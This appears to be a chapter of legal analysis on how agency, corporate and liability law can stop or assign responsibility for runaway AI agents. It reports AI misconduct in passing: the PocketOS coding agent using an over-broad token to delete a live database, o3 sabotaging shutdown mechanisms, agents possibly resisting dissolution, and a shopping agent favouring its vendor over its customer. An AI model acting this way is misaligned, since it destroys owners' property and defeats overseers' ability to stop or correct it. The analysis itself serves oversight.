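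With software, there was no actual authority to revoke, because a program isn't a person who can hold it. The distributor will very probably still have to pay. A court could treat the order as the distributor's own message, sent through a login that the distributor left working. Or it could apply apparent authority by analogy, because the distributor's conduct led the supplier to trust orders from that account. The Restatement also makes a person liable for carelessly causing such a belief, if someone justifiably relies on it and is worse off as a result. A supplier that has already sent the van would have a good claim on that basis. The director's message in the chat window is no defence to any of these arguments, because the supplier couldn't see it.

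An email to the supplier at 12:02 would change the result, because the supplier could no longer reasonably believe that the distributor wanted the pans. A very unusual order might do the same. But it is hard to say what a supplier reasonably believed about one of dozens of identical orders if only its software had processed it.

The biggest difference between the human buyer and the program is that, after the distributor pays, only the human can owe it money. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has authority to spend $100, spends $150, and owes the extra $50. If the program made the purchase, the distributor would have to find a person or company that had broken a promise, such as a contractor who had agreed to disable the login at noon and forgot.

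If somebody had disabled the login, the supplier's website would have rejected the order and the question of authority would not have arisen. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that ordinary notice is too slow for agents that deal with many suppliers at once, so the owner may still be bound by an agent's orders until each supplier is notified. It proposes sending a revocation directly to the suppliers' systems, which would then refuse the agent's orders, and having contracts treat that message as legal notice. It concedes that binding suppliers outside those contracts might require legislation.

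### A token that could do too much

A coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, a car rental software company, had access far beyond its task and deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the original account in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token the agent found only to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage volumes at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent made one request, with no confirmation step, and nine seconds later the database and the backups stored with it were gone. Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* both date the deletion to 24 April 2026.

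A human contractor with the same task could not reasonably have believed that PocketOS wanted its live database deleted, so the contractor would have lacked actual authority. Apparent authority is harder to assess. Railway received a valid token from its customer's account and could not have known that Crane meant it only for domains, but Railway had also designed the token. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

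Crane consulted lawyers, but a ruling on authority couldn't have protected the data, because Railway's system checked only whether the token was valid. PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, as its dashboard already did for people, so an owner who learns of an unauthorised deletion within that time can still cancel it.

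### Responsible for control one never used

Courts also use the right to control to decide who is liable when a worker causes harm. An employer is liable for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, and the Restatement treats an agent as an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. The principal doesn't have to use that right. Suppose the distributor may tell its delivery driver which route to take and how fast to go, but never does. If the driver hits a parked car on the way to a customer, the distributor is liable, even though it left the driver alone and nobody at head office could have stopped the vehicle. It would have a defence if the driver had gone off on a purely personal errand.

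The rule makes sense, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by supervising less. But a court can then find that a company had the right to control someone without finding that it could have prevented the accident. Some contract terms are therefore riskier than they look. If the distributor bargained for the right to direct the vendor's engineers in detail, it might become liable for their mistakes and still be unable to stop the agent in the middle of the night. A stop button would be more useful and less likely to make the distributor liable for the engineers' mistakes.

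Software can't be an employee under this test, but companies have had little success using that to avoid liability. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A civil tribunal in British Columbia called the suggestion "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* still cited the decision in November 2026 as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as a responsible party. Some legislatures have since barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

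In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the company that supplies the software, which can be an agent because it is a legal person. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023, he sued Workday for discrimination, arguing that it was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated the task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

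That July 2024 ruling only let the case continue. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action covering about 1.1 billion applications. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. In March, the court declined to dismiss the age claims. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up that order as "not much, carry on". The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

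### Agency law as a guide for engineers

Desai and Riedl think agency law shouldn't be applied directly to software, partly because treating programs like people could shield the companies behind them. They would instead use it as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and have engineers find the solutions. They are confident in this approach in large part because of APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. A software agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, and the seller can demand proof of who is buying and refuse orders above a limit. Such a refusal stops the program from placing the order, whereas a human agent can still break a rule and risk the penalty.

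This is a good answer to the 12:05 problem, provided that the seller builds the check. But in the PocketOS case, the API between the agent and the database carried out the deletion at once, without a check. Railway was responsible for building one, and PocketOS learned that it was missing only when the data disappeared.

Desai and Riedl also propose that developers train agents to follow something like the duty of loyalty. In their earlier paper, they imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. The customer may never know about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would be breaking the law.

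The same example supports an objection to the whole analogy, because an AI agent has no single principal. The distributor tells its agent what to buy, but the vendor that built the product can add instructions that take priority, the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and the host can switch the agent off. The Restatement allows an agent to have several principals, though the agent must deal with each in good faith and disclose the conflict. But each of those principals has agreed to the relationship with the agent, whereas the distributor has agreed only to the vendor's standard terms and may be unable to see the vendor's instructions, let alone revoke them.

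The objection seems to me a good reason not to treat the distributor as a principal in the full legal sense, because other companies hold much of the control that a principal should have. It is a weaker objection to Desai and Riedl's proposal, since a developer could still build an agent that never lets the vendor's commercial deals override the customer's instructions on price. But it would be difficult to persuade the developer to do this, because the proposal depends on voluntary standards, and the companies that would have to adopt them profit from the deals.

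### Agents that create agents

A manager can supervise only so many people, a limit known as the span of control. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that overseeing even one fast AI agent already exceeds a person's span of control, and that the problem becomes acute when agents create more agents. It compares the person responsible with a parent, who can supervise one or more children because parent and children act at about the same speed. The person responsible for an AI agent may not even know that it has launched others.

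Human agents can appoint subagents too, but only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for their conduct. If the distributor's head of purchasing hired an assistant who ordered too many pans, the distributor could hold the head of purchasing responsible. When a program launches another program, there is no person in between for the principal to hold responsible.

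Suppose the purchasing agent launches five sub-agents, each of those launches five, and each of those launches five more. That makes 156 agents, counting the original. If each asks the human supervisor two questions an hour, a question arrives about every 12 seconds. The supervisor would soon be approving requests without reading them.

The paper's remedy is to have the responsible person make the decisions in advance. Written limits would specify how many agents an agent may create and what each may spend, and a separate program would check every action against them before it happened. Each new agent would get a credential derived from its creator's, so revoking the original credential would disable the others. The paper acknowledges that revocation wouldn't stop a copy that somebody ran on outside hardware, though businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. Simulations to measure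 how much harm the scheme prevents were still under way in November.

The argument is convincing about approving actions but less convincing about stopping them. Nobody can review the work of 156 agents, but one person can shut them all down if they share a host or depend on one credential. Knight's staff couldn't have reviewed 4 million trades either, but they could have disconnected the router. Shutdown is harder when an agent's sub-agents have found their own credentials, as the PocketOS agent did.

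### Which remedies stop the orders

The table compares the remedies as applied to a human buyer and to the purchasing agent. It includes disabling the login, which is relevant to the comparison even though it isn't a remedy under agency law.

| Step | Effect on a human buyer | Effect on the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to stop | The buyer has a duty to obey | It stops only if the software acts on the message |
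| Revoking its authority | The buyer loses the right to place orders | None, while the login works |
| Telling the supplier | Later orders generally don't bind the distributor, and the supplier can refuse them | The same |
| Claiming the loss | The buyer may have to pay | Someone else may have to pay, such as a contractor who broke a promise |
| Disabling the login | The buyer can't order through the website | The same |

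Telling the supplier that a software agent lacks authority to buy is the only step in agency law that can reliably block a purchase, because people at the supplier can then refuse the order. The agent keeps running and can try another supplier. Claims for money only determine who pays for pans the agent has already bought.

The night supervisor should therefore disable the login first, then email the suppliers immediately. The email is still worth sending after the login is disabled, because a sub-agent may have another password, and the distributor will be in a much better position to refuse the next pallet if the supplier already knew.

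## Corporate law and owners who do not manage

A retired teacher who owns a thousand shares in the kitchen-equipment distributor is one of the company's owners, but she can't order the night supervisor to disable the purchasing agent's login. The agent belongs to the company, not to her. Her shares give her a vote, a claim to any dividend and some protection against dishonest directors.

Millions of people own businesses without running them, and lawyers have spent about a century on the problems this causes. Many of their solutions rely on the manager being a person.

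### Shareholders, directors and managers

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). In many of the largest American companies, so many people held shares that no single shareholder had enough votes to choose the board of directors. Berle and Means classed 44 percent of the 200 largest companies outside finance as controlled by their management. In these companies, the managers proposed the candidates, got most shareholders' permission to vote on their behalf, and so in effect chose their own supervisors. "Control" here means the power to choose the board, which is different from the ability to halt a machine.

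Company law gives shareholders several ways to influence managers. The table shows how each works if an AI agent does the managing.

| Device | Effect on a human manager | Effect on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | New directors can replace the manager | New directors can replace the agent, if they are able to stop it |
| Dismissal by the board | The manager loses the job and hands over the keys | None, until somebody disables its credentials or shuts it down |
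| Fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty) | The company can sue a manager who breaches them | The agent owes none, so the company has to sue a person |
| Disclosure | A manager who falsifies the accounts risks a fine or prison | Only the people who publish the agent's figures face a penalty |

Shareholders can remove directors whether the managers are people or programs, but the process is slow. In Britain, a shareholder who wants a vote on removing a director must generally give the company 28 days' notice. In that time, the purchasing agent would buy about £8 million of pans at £12,000 an hour. The directors can act much faster because they only have to phone someone who has the password.

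Dismissal and fiduciary duties depend much more on the manager being human. A board resolution dismissing the purchasing agent would not stop it, just as the managing director's chat message did not stop the 12:05 order.

### The duty to monitor

Directors can't watch everything their company does, so courts have had to decide how much oversight to require of them. The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996), from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the problem. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings such problems to their attention, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would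 make them liable.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can fail in their duty of oversight. They may never set up a reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about such problems. The court let a shareholder's case against the directors proceed because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

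If a company lets AI agents do its buying, selling and paying, the agents' behaviour is about as important to it as food safety was to Blue Bell. Its board would be wise to have a list of the agents and their spending limits, a named person able to stop each one, and regular reports of failures. It should also ask for the results of drills in stopping them. If the directors read a report that stopping the purchasing agent took 90 minutes in a drill, and did nothing, a shareholder could later use that report against them.

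The duty has limits, though, because it requires only an honest attempt at oversight, not a good system. Even a compliance review as thin as Knight Capital's might protect directors from this kind of claim. Directors also won't monitor the AI system at all hours themselves, so their job is to make sure that someone else does and has a working off switch.

Replacing human managers with software also reduces the number of people who have a duty to monitor the business. In 2023, a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that senior officers, like directors, must monitor the areas they run. If a company replaced its head of purchasing with an AI agent, one fewer person would have a legal duty to notice that the company was buying too many pans.

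### A company with no members

If you asked a hundred lawyers whether a robot could buy a house, they would probably all say no, according to Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Bayern, a law professor in Florida, thinks that they would be wrong in practice, because a robot could run a company that buys the house. An ordinary Delaware corporation won't do, since its directors must be natural persons. But a limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern sets out four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

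1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves no members.

The company then holds title to the program, and the program makes the company's decisions, so no human has either title or control. The company could still sign contracts, own property and be sued, and the founder could keep a lawyer on retainer to answer lawsuits. One of Bayern's fairly modest examples is a network of vending machines that might charge less if it didn't have to make a profit for an owner.

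The main statutory obstacle is a rule in the uniform LLC act, a model law that several states have adopted. The rule dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90 days give children time, for example, to decide whether to join a family company after their last surviving parent dies. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern argues that a founder can remove the limit in the operating agreement. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and this one isn't on the list, although another ground for dissolution is. Bayern concedes that the omission may have been an oversight.

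Matthew Scherer, the main critic of this reading, argues from the statutory definitions that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions aren't meant to serve as rules, and that the same statute lets a company survive for a while without members. Virginia's statute even provides for a company that starts with no members.

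I think Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But going from a 90-day gap for grieving families to a company that never has an owner again is a bigger step, and a judge could reasonably refuse to take it. The founder could instead have two LLCs own each other, or recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no. In the second scheme, the strangers would own the company but could not change even its prices. A founder needs only one state to allow such a scheme, because the other states apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs.

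LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* is the best-known reply from people who accept that Bayern's method might work and are alarmed by it. Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarises the worry as evading responsibility, hiding illegal activity and weakening democratic control. A simpler worry for anyone trying to stop a malfunctioning agent is that nobody inside a memberless company has the authority to do so.

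Argentina's government wants to allow something similar through a bill that would replace a 1972 companies law. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections in the Senate about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The bill makes human shareholders optional, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, even the most autonomous type of company would need two human roles. A legal representative would sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. Claimants would know whom to sue, but neither role necessarily includes login access to the AI system. In early October, when the proposal was still a bill, Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas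 por IA*, thought it owed more to some leaders' fascination with technology than to real business prospects.

### Companies that people own and AI runs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would let AI agents run companies but require human owners. They call their proposed company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would work like this:

1. People form the company and disclose that they own it. A public registry records this, along with any change of owner.
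2. An owner gives an AI manager the company's master key, which can sign contracts and spend money.
3. The manager issues narrower credentials to other agents. One might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Banks and suppliers check each credential against the registry before they deal with an agent.

Anything an agent does with a valid credential counts as the company's act, so the company can't avoid paying a bill by saying that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions. A supplier wouldn't need to work out what the purchasing agent was allowed to buy, because an order above the agent's registered limit would fail the check.

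The proposal also offers a substitute for the threat of dismissal. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If the company owns both, and a court can take them away, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep the company out of trouble and to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that choose badly to run out of money and disappear, leaving the better-organised ones.

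This might work for an agent that understands lawsuits and takes them into account. It wouldn't help with a program whose pallet count is wrong. Knight's router kept trading while it ruined the firm, and the prospect of damages could not have affected it. Market selection also works only after an agent has done harm, so it wouldn't protect the first few suppliers.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, and require businesses to verify them. They don't rely on voluntary registration, partly because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first. Argentina's bill would require an automated company to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and answer for its agents with its assets. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog,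 they criticize the bill because it has no system for identifying which company's agents caused a harm.

Brensing prefers a structure of two ordinary companies. An AI system runs an operating company day to day, and a holding company owns that company and serves as its director. A human controls the holding company and has the authority to veto decisions and shut the system down. Cyprus and Malta allow one company to be another's director, and a pilot in Cyprus is under development. The plan includes independent audits and lists events, such as a crime or a security breach, that suspend the AI system's autonomy and put the holding company in charge.

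On paper, this is the clearest answer to who stops the agents. But shutdown authority is a right to control, and the person who has it also needs a working login to use it. Someone must also notice and judge some of the events on the list, such as a systematic departure from the company's purpose. Brensing also wants arbitrary or unexplained shutdowns to damage the holding company's reputation and expose it to legal claims, because the plan is meant to protect the AI system from people as well as people from the AI system. That could make a careful person hesitate to shut the system down. A default in favour of pausing, like OpenAI's, would be safer.

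Suppose each of these companies is running a purchasing agent that goes wrong, and somebody wants it stopped at noon tomorrow.

| Company | Who inside could stop the agent | Whom else a court could order to act |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor | The directors, through staff with a login | The bank, the cloud company and the model vendor |
| Bayern's company without members | Nobody | The same outside firms |
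| An A-corp | The AI manager; the human owner, if the owner kept the power to revoke the master key or shut down the machines | The same outside firms, and whoever runs the registry |
| Brensing's two-tier company | The person behind the holding company, with a working login | The same outside firms |

Revoking an A-corp's key would stop purchases from every supplier that checks the registry, but the program could go on deleting files or sending emails until its host turned it off. An owner who had given the AI manager the only master key and kept no way to cancel it would be little better placed than the retired teacher.

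### Members of blockchain organisations

Courts have dealt with organisations that have owners of a sort but no managers. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote with tokens on how to run a set of smart contracts. Judges have not accepted the argument that nobody is in charge of such an organisation.

The company bZeroX ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021, its founders handed control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, and told members that this would make the project "future-proof" against regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO the next year. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this as valid service and held that the DAO could be sued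 as an unincorporated association. Nobody filed a defence. In June 2023, the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO and the companies hosting its website to shut the site down.

In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC treated everyone who had voted with tokens as a member, and held the founders personally liable on that basis. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would discourage people from voting. Her objection seems right, since a token holder could avoid the risk of liability by taking no part in running the organisation.

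In November 2021, an attacker tricked a developer on the same project into opening a malicious email, obtained private keys and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued, and in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) a judge in San Diego let them argue that the DAO was a general partnership. The law may treat a business as a general partnership if people run it together without registering it as anything else, and each partner can be liable for all its debts. Investors that had held voting tokens had to stay in the case, although an investor with a small share of the votes could hardly have made a developer protect the keys.

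In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another California judge took a similar view of Lido, a service through which people pool their ether to earn rewards. A man who had lost money on Lido tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. The judge found it plausible that Lido was a partnership and that three of the firms were partners. He dismissed the claim against the fourth because the plaintiff had alleged too little about its part in running Lido.

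The bZx and Lido rulings only let the claims continue, and the Ooki judgment went undefended, so none of them is a full test. Still, under these decisions a member of an unregistered DAO could lose personal assets, such as a house. That member may have as little control as Berle and Means's shareholders, who could lose only what they had paid for their shares. Registration is an obvious remedy, and Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs as legal entities.

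These lawsuits may push members to vote for a safer system, but one member can't change the code alone, and a vote takes time. If the contracts are immutable, as Tornado Cash's pools are, even a unanimous vote can't change them. The order about the website was the part of the Ooki judgment most likely to stop anything, because a hosting company can take down a site in minutes.

### What a court can take over

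A court that wants to stop a company's agents, and not just charge someone for the damage, can appoint a receiver. This is a person who takes charge of a company or its property under the court's supervision. Suppose a company with no members runs agents that are cheating customers, and a regulator finds out. The usual steps would be roughly these:

1. The regulator sues the company and delivers the papers to its registered agent, the contact that American states require an LLC to have.
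2. It asks a judge for an urgent order freezing the company's bank accounts, and sends the order to the bank.
3. The judge appoints a receiver with authority over the company's property and contracts.
4. The receiver shows the order to the cloud company and the model vendor, takes over the administrator's accounts, saves the records and shuts down the agents.

The last step is possible because a computing contract gives the company rights against its cloud provider, and the receiver can exercise those rights in the company's place. The provider might prefer to cancel the contract, which would also stop the agents, but the receiver should ask for the records first. If the machines are in another part of the United States, a federal receiver can get authority over them by filing papers there within ten days of being appointed.

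When there is evidence of fraud, all this can happen within perhaps a day or two, but probably not by noon tomorrow. An unpaid supplier would find it harder, because the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that federal judges generally can't freeze a company's assets over an ordinary debt before the creditor has won the case. State courts have some procedures of their own, but the supplier may do better to stop deliveries of pans.

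A receiver depends on banks and hosts that obey the court. Cryptocurrency is more difficult because no bank can freeze a wallet when only the software has the key. Bayern suggests that a court could enforce a judgment by having someone break into the system and seize the key. That might work on an ordinary server. If the key is inside sealed hardware, the receiver may have to choose between leaving the agent running and switching off the machine, which would leave the money inaccessible.

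Dissolution stops less than receivership does, although it sounds more final. It ends a company's legal existence once somebody has paid its debts and distributed what is left. The program can run without the company, so a person still has to shut it down. Judges are also reluctant to dissolve a company that may be useful. Bayern quotes a Delaware court describing dissolution as a remedy it "grants sparingly". Members often ask for dissolution, so when a company has none, the state or some other outsider has to bring the case.

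Agents might also resist the dissolution of an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an agent might accept the shutdown of one copy if the company carried on with its money and commitments. That would be useful, because in 2025 experiments they cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. But if agents come to treat the company's survival as their own, they would have more reason to resist dissolution than any other order. A court would be wise to have the host cut off the agents before anyone files the dissolution papers.

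A company's owners normally risk only what they have invested, but a court can "pierce the veil" and make them pay the company's debts if, for example, they have mixed its money with their own or used it to commit fraud. The court may also consider whether they gave the company too little money for the risks it took. American courts are reluctant to pierce the veil. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. Its owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this wasn't enough by itself to make him personally liable. Somebody could similarly put each AI agent in a fleet into its own nearly empty A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and propose that courts pierce the veil more readily than they do now.

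Bayern's designs make piercing the corporate veil less useful to a court. A company with no members has no owner to hold liable, and if two companies own each other, piercing the veil of one leads only to the other. The founder may still be liable for carelessly starting a dangerous system, since an LLC doesn't protect people from claims over their own negligence, but by then the founder may have given up every password needed to control the system.

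## Liability without control, and laws that require a means of stopping

A court could still make that founder pay for damage the founder can no longer prevent. Some lawmakers hope the threat of paying will make people keep control of their AI systems, while others want to require an off switch by law.

### Why an owner might have to pay anyway

Suppose the distributor's purchasing agent, looking for a better price on steel pans, sends so many requests to a small supplier's website that the site goes down for a day. The supplier loses £20,000. The night supervisor does everything right, but the site crashes before anyone could have stopped the agent.

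There is a good case for making the distributor pay. It chose to deploy the agent, keeps whatever the agent saves, and could have capped the number of requests before turning the agent on. The supplier had no say in whether to deploy the agent and couldn't change its settings.

American judges have long asked what an owner could have done beforehand to prevent harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke adrift in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of taking a precaution is less than the harm multiplied by its probability. He made the barge's owner bear part of the loss because nobody was aboard to save the barge.

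Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of crashing the supplier's site, for an expected harm of £1,000 a year. A cap on requests costs £300 a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent, which reduces the expected harm to £200. An engineer who watched the agent all night could prevent the remaining harm, but would cost £30,000.

Under a negligence rule, people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. The distributor would install the cap, do without the engineer, and owe nothing if the site crashed anyway. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The distributor would make the same two choices but have to pay for the crash.

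Strict liability therefore doesn't give the distributor a better means of stopping this agent. The law professor Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that it does give people a reason to consider how much of a risky activity to take on. If the distributor ran fifty such agents, the remaining harm would be £10,000 a year, and the suppliers would bear all of it under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the supplier also doesn't have to prove which safeguards were worth their cost, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the software.

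### Fairness and the responsibility gap

The distributor could object that it doesn't deserve blame for something it couldn't prevent. Honoré, whose list of the features of ownership includes the duty to prevent harm, offered a reply in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988). He argued that people who take a risk get the benefit when it turns out well, so it is fair for them to bear the loss when it turns out badly, provided they are able to succeed more often than not.

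This reply works against the distributor, whose agent saves it money on most nights, but not against someone who never took the risk, such as a woman who inherits her father's laptop with a forgotten agent still running on it. The fairness objection seems right in her case, at least until she learns about the agent and has a chance to turn it off.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a more radical objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine that learns from experience may do things neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control over the machine to be morally responsible for what it does. People would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the machines' actions.

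This argument is about blame, and the law can order someone to pay without blaming them. But some legal claims require an intention, and a program's intentions have no legal standing. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX centre, address this in a white paper on what they call the "phantom agent", a system that acts in the world but is not a subject of responsibility in law. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, explain their proposal. Courts already treat companies as having intentions, although companies have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a developer, deployer or user. The court would consider five factors:

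- how far the system went beyond what a person had told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- where someone deployed it, and whether the people there were vulnerable.

The proposal shows that a court can hold someone responsible for software without making the software a legal person. But the further an agent departs from its instructions, the more its conduct looks like its own plan and the less it looks like the plan of the person who instructed it. The fairness objection is therefore strongest where the first factor most favours finding an intention.

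Liability also fails to deter owners who don't expect to pay. Suppose a company with £10,000 in the bank runs an agent that has a 1 percent chance of doing £1 million of damage. The expected harm is £10,000, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is £100. It has no financial reason to spend £500 on a safeguard, even if it would remove the danger entirely. Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full million would insist on the safeguard or charge more without it.

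Insurance is less useful when nobody can identify the owner, because such an owner is unlikely to buy it. The hackers behind PlugX could ignore all civil liability rules.

### Tigers, horses and AI agents

English law already makes people pay for damage done by some animals that they couldn't have controlled. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, however securely it was caged. The keeper of a dog or a horse is liable without fault only if the animal had characteristics that made the harm likely or severe, and the keeper knew about them. Those characteristics must also be unusual for the species or appear only in particular circumstances.

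In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened some horses, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The owners hadn't been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two, because horses are dangerous when they bolt in panic and the owners knew that horses can do this.

Under the Act, anyone who owns or possesses an animal is its keeper, and a person who stops doing either remains its keeper until someone else takes over. A tiger's escape therefore doesn't end the zoo's liability for it. The owner of the escaped sea lion lost title to it, but losing title need not end liability. If English law treated software the same way, an owner who abandoned a purchasing agent would remain liable for it until someone else took it over.

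In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock classifies AI agents by comparing them to dogs and their wild relatives. He rates an agent on how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how closely it is tied to a responsible party or how much people can control it.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pitbull: a military AI system |
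| Wild | Fox: the agent that attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an ownerless agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

The domestication scale combines having an owner with being controllable, but an agent can have one without the other. Weinstock treats the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh as a fox, on the grounds that it had no owner and nobody could control it. But it apparently had an operator who could have stopped it, so it was more like a Pomeranian without a collar. Weinstock does suggest collars, for example by having a bank's website refuse any agent that doesn't identify its owner.

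Like Pearson, Weinstock worries about chains of agents too long to trace to a person. The last-keeper rule would not help in those cases, because a victim would first have to identify the last keeper.

It would also be difficult to decide which AI systems the law should treat like tigers. The Animals Act classifies whole species, so a court doesn't need to assess the temperament of a particular tiger. But the same AI model can summarise a newsletter for one customer and move money for another. Weinstock points out that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, which suggests that the law should classify agents by their permissions rather than by the model they run on. The distributor could then move its agent into a safer class by lowering its spending limit.

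### Liability for makers and users

The European Union's Product Liability Directive puts liability mainly on manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises changes to the product, or even if it is only able to supply software updates.

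This is much less than operational control. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower and can send it new software overnight. The company can't see when a mower is heading for the neighbour's greenhouse, and has no way to stop it. Under the Directive, the mower is still within the company's control, so the company may have to pay if it failed to supply an update that would have made the mower safe. This seems fair, because the company could have supplied the update. The Directive's recitals make an exception where the owner was offered the update and didn't install it.

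The Directive wouldn't help the supplier whose website crashed. Only human beings can claim under it, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for business. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

California has taken a different approach with AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The statute prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Ownership isn't on that list, so the statute would not cover a company that merely held the copyright in a program. As Lee and colleagues explain, AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, and defendants may still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was partly at fault.

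If the supplier sued the distributor in California, the distributor couldn't use "the agent did it" as a defense. It could still argue that it had installed a sensible cap on requests and that nobody could have foreseen the crash. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of their limits, tests and approval steps for this purpose.

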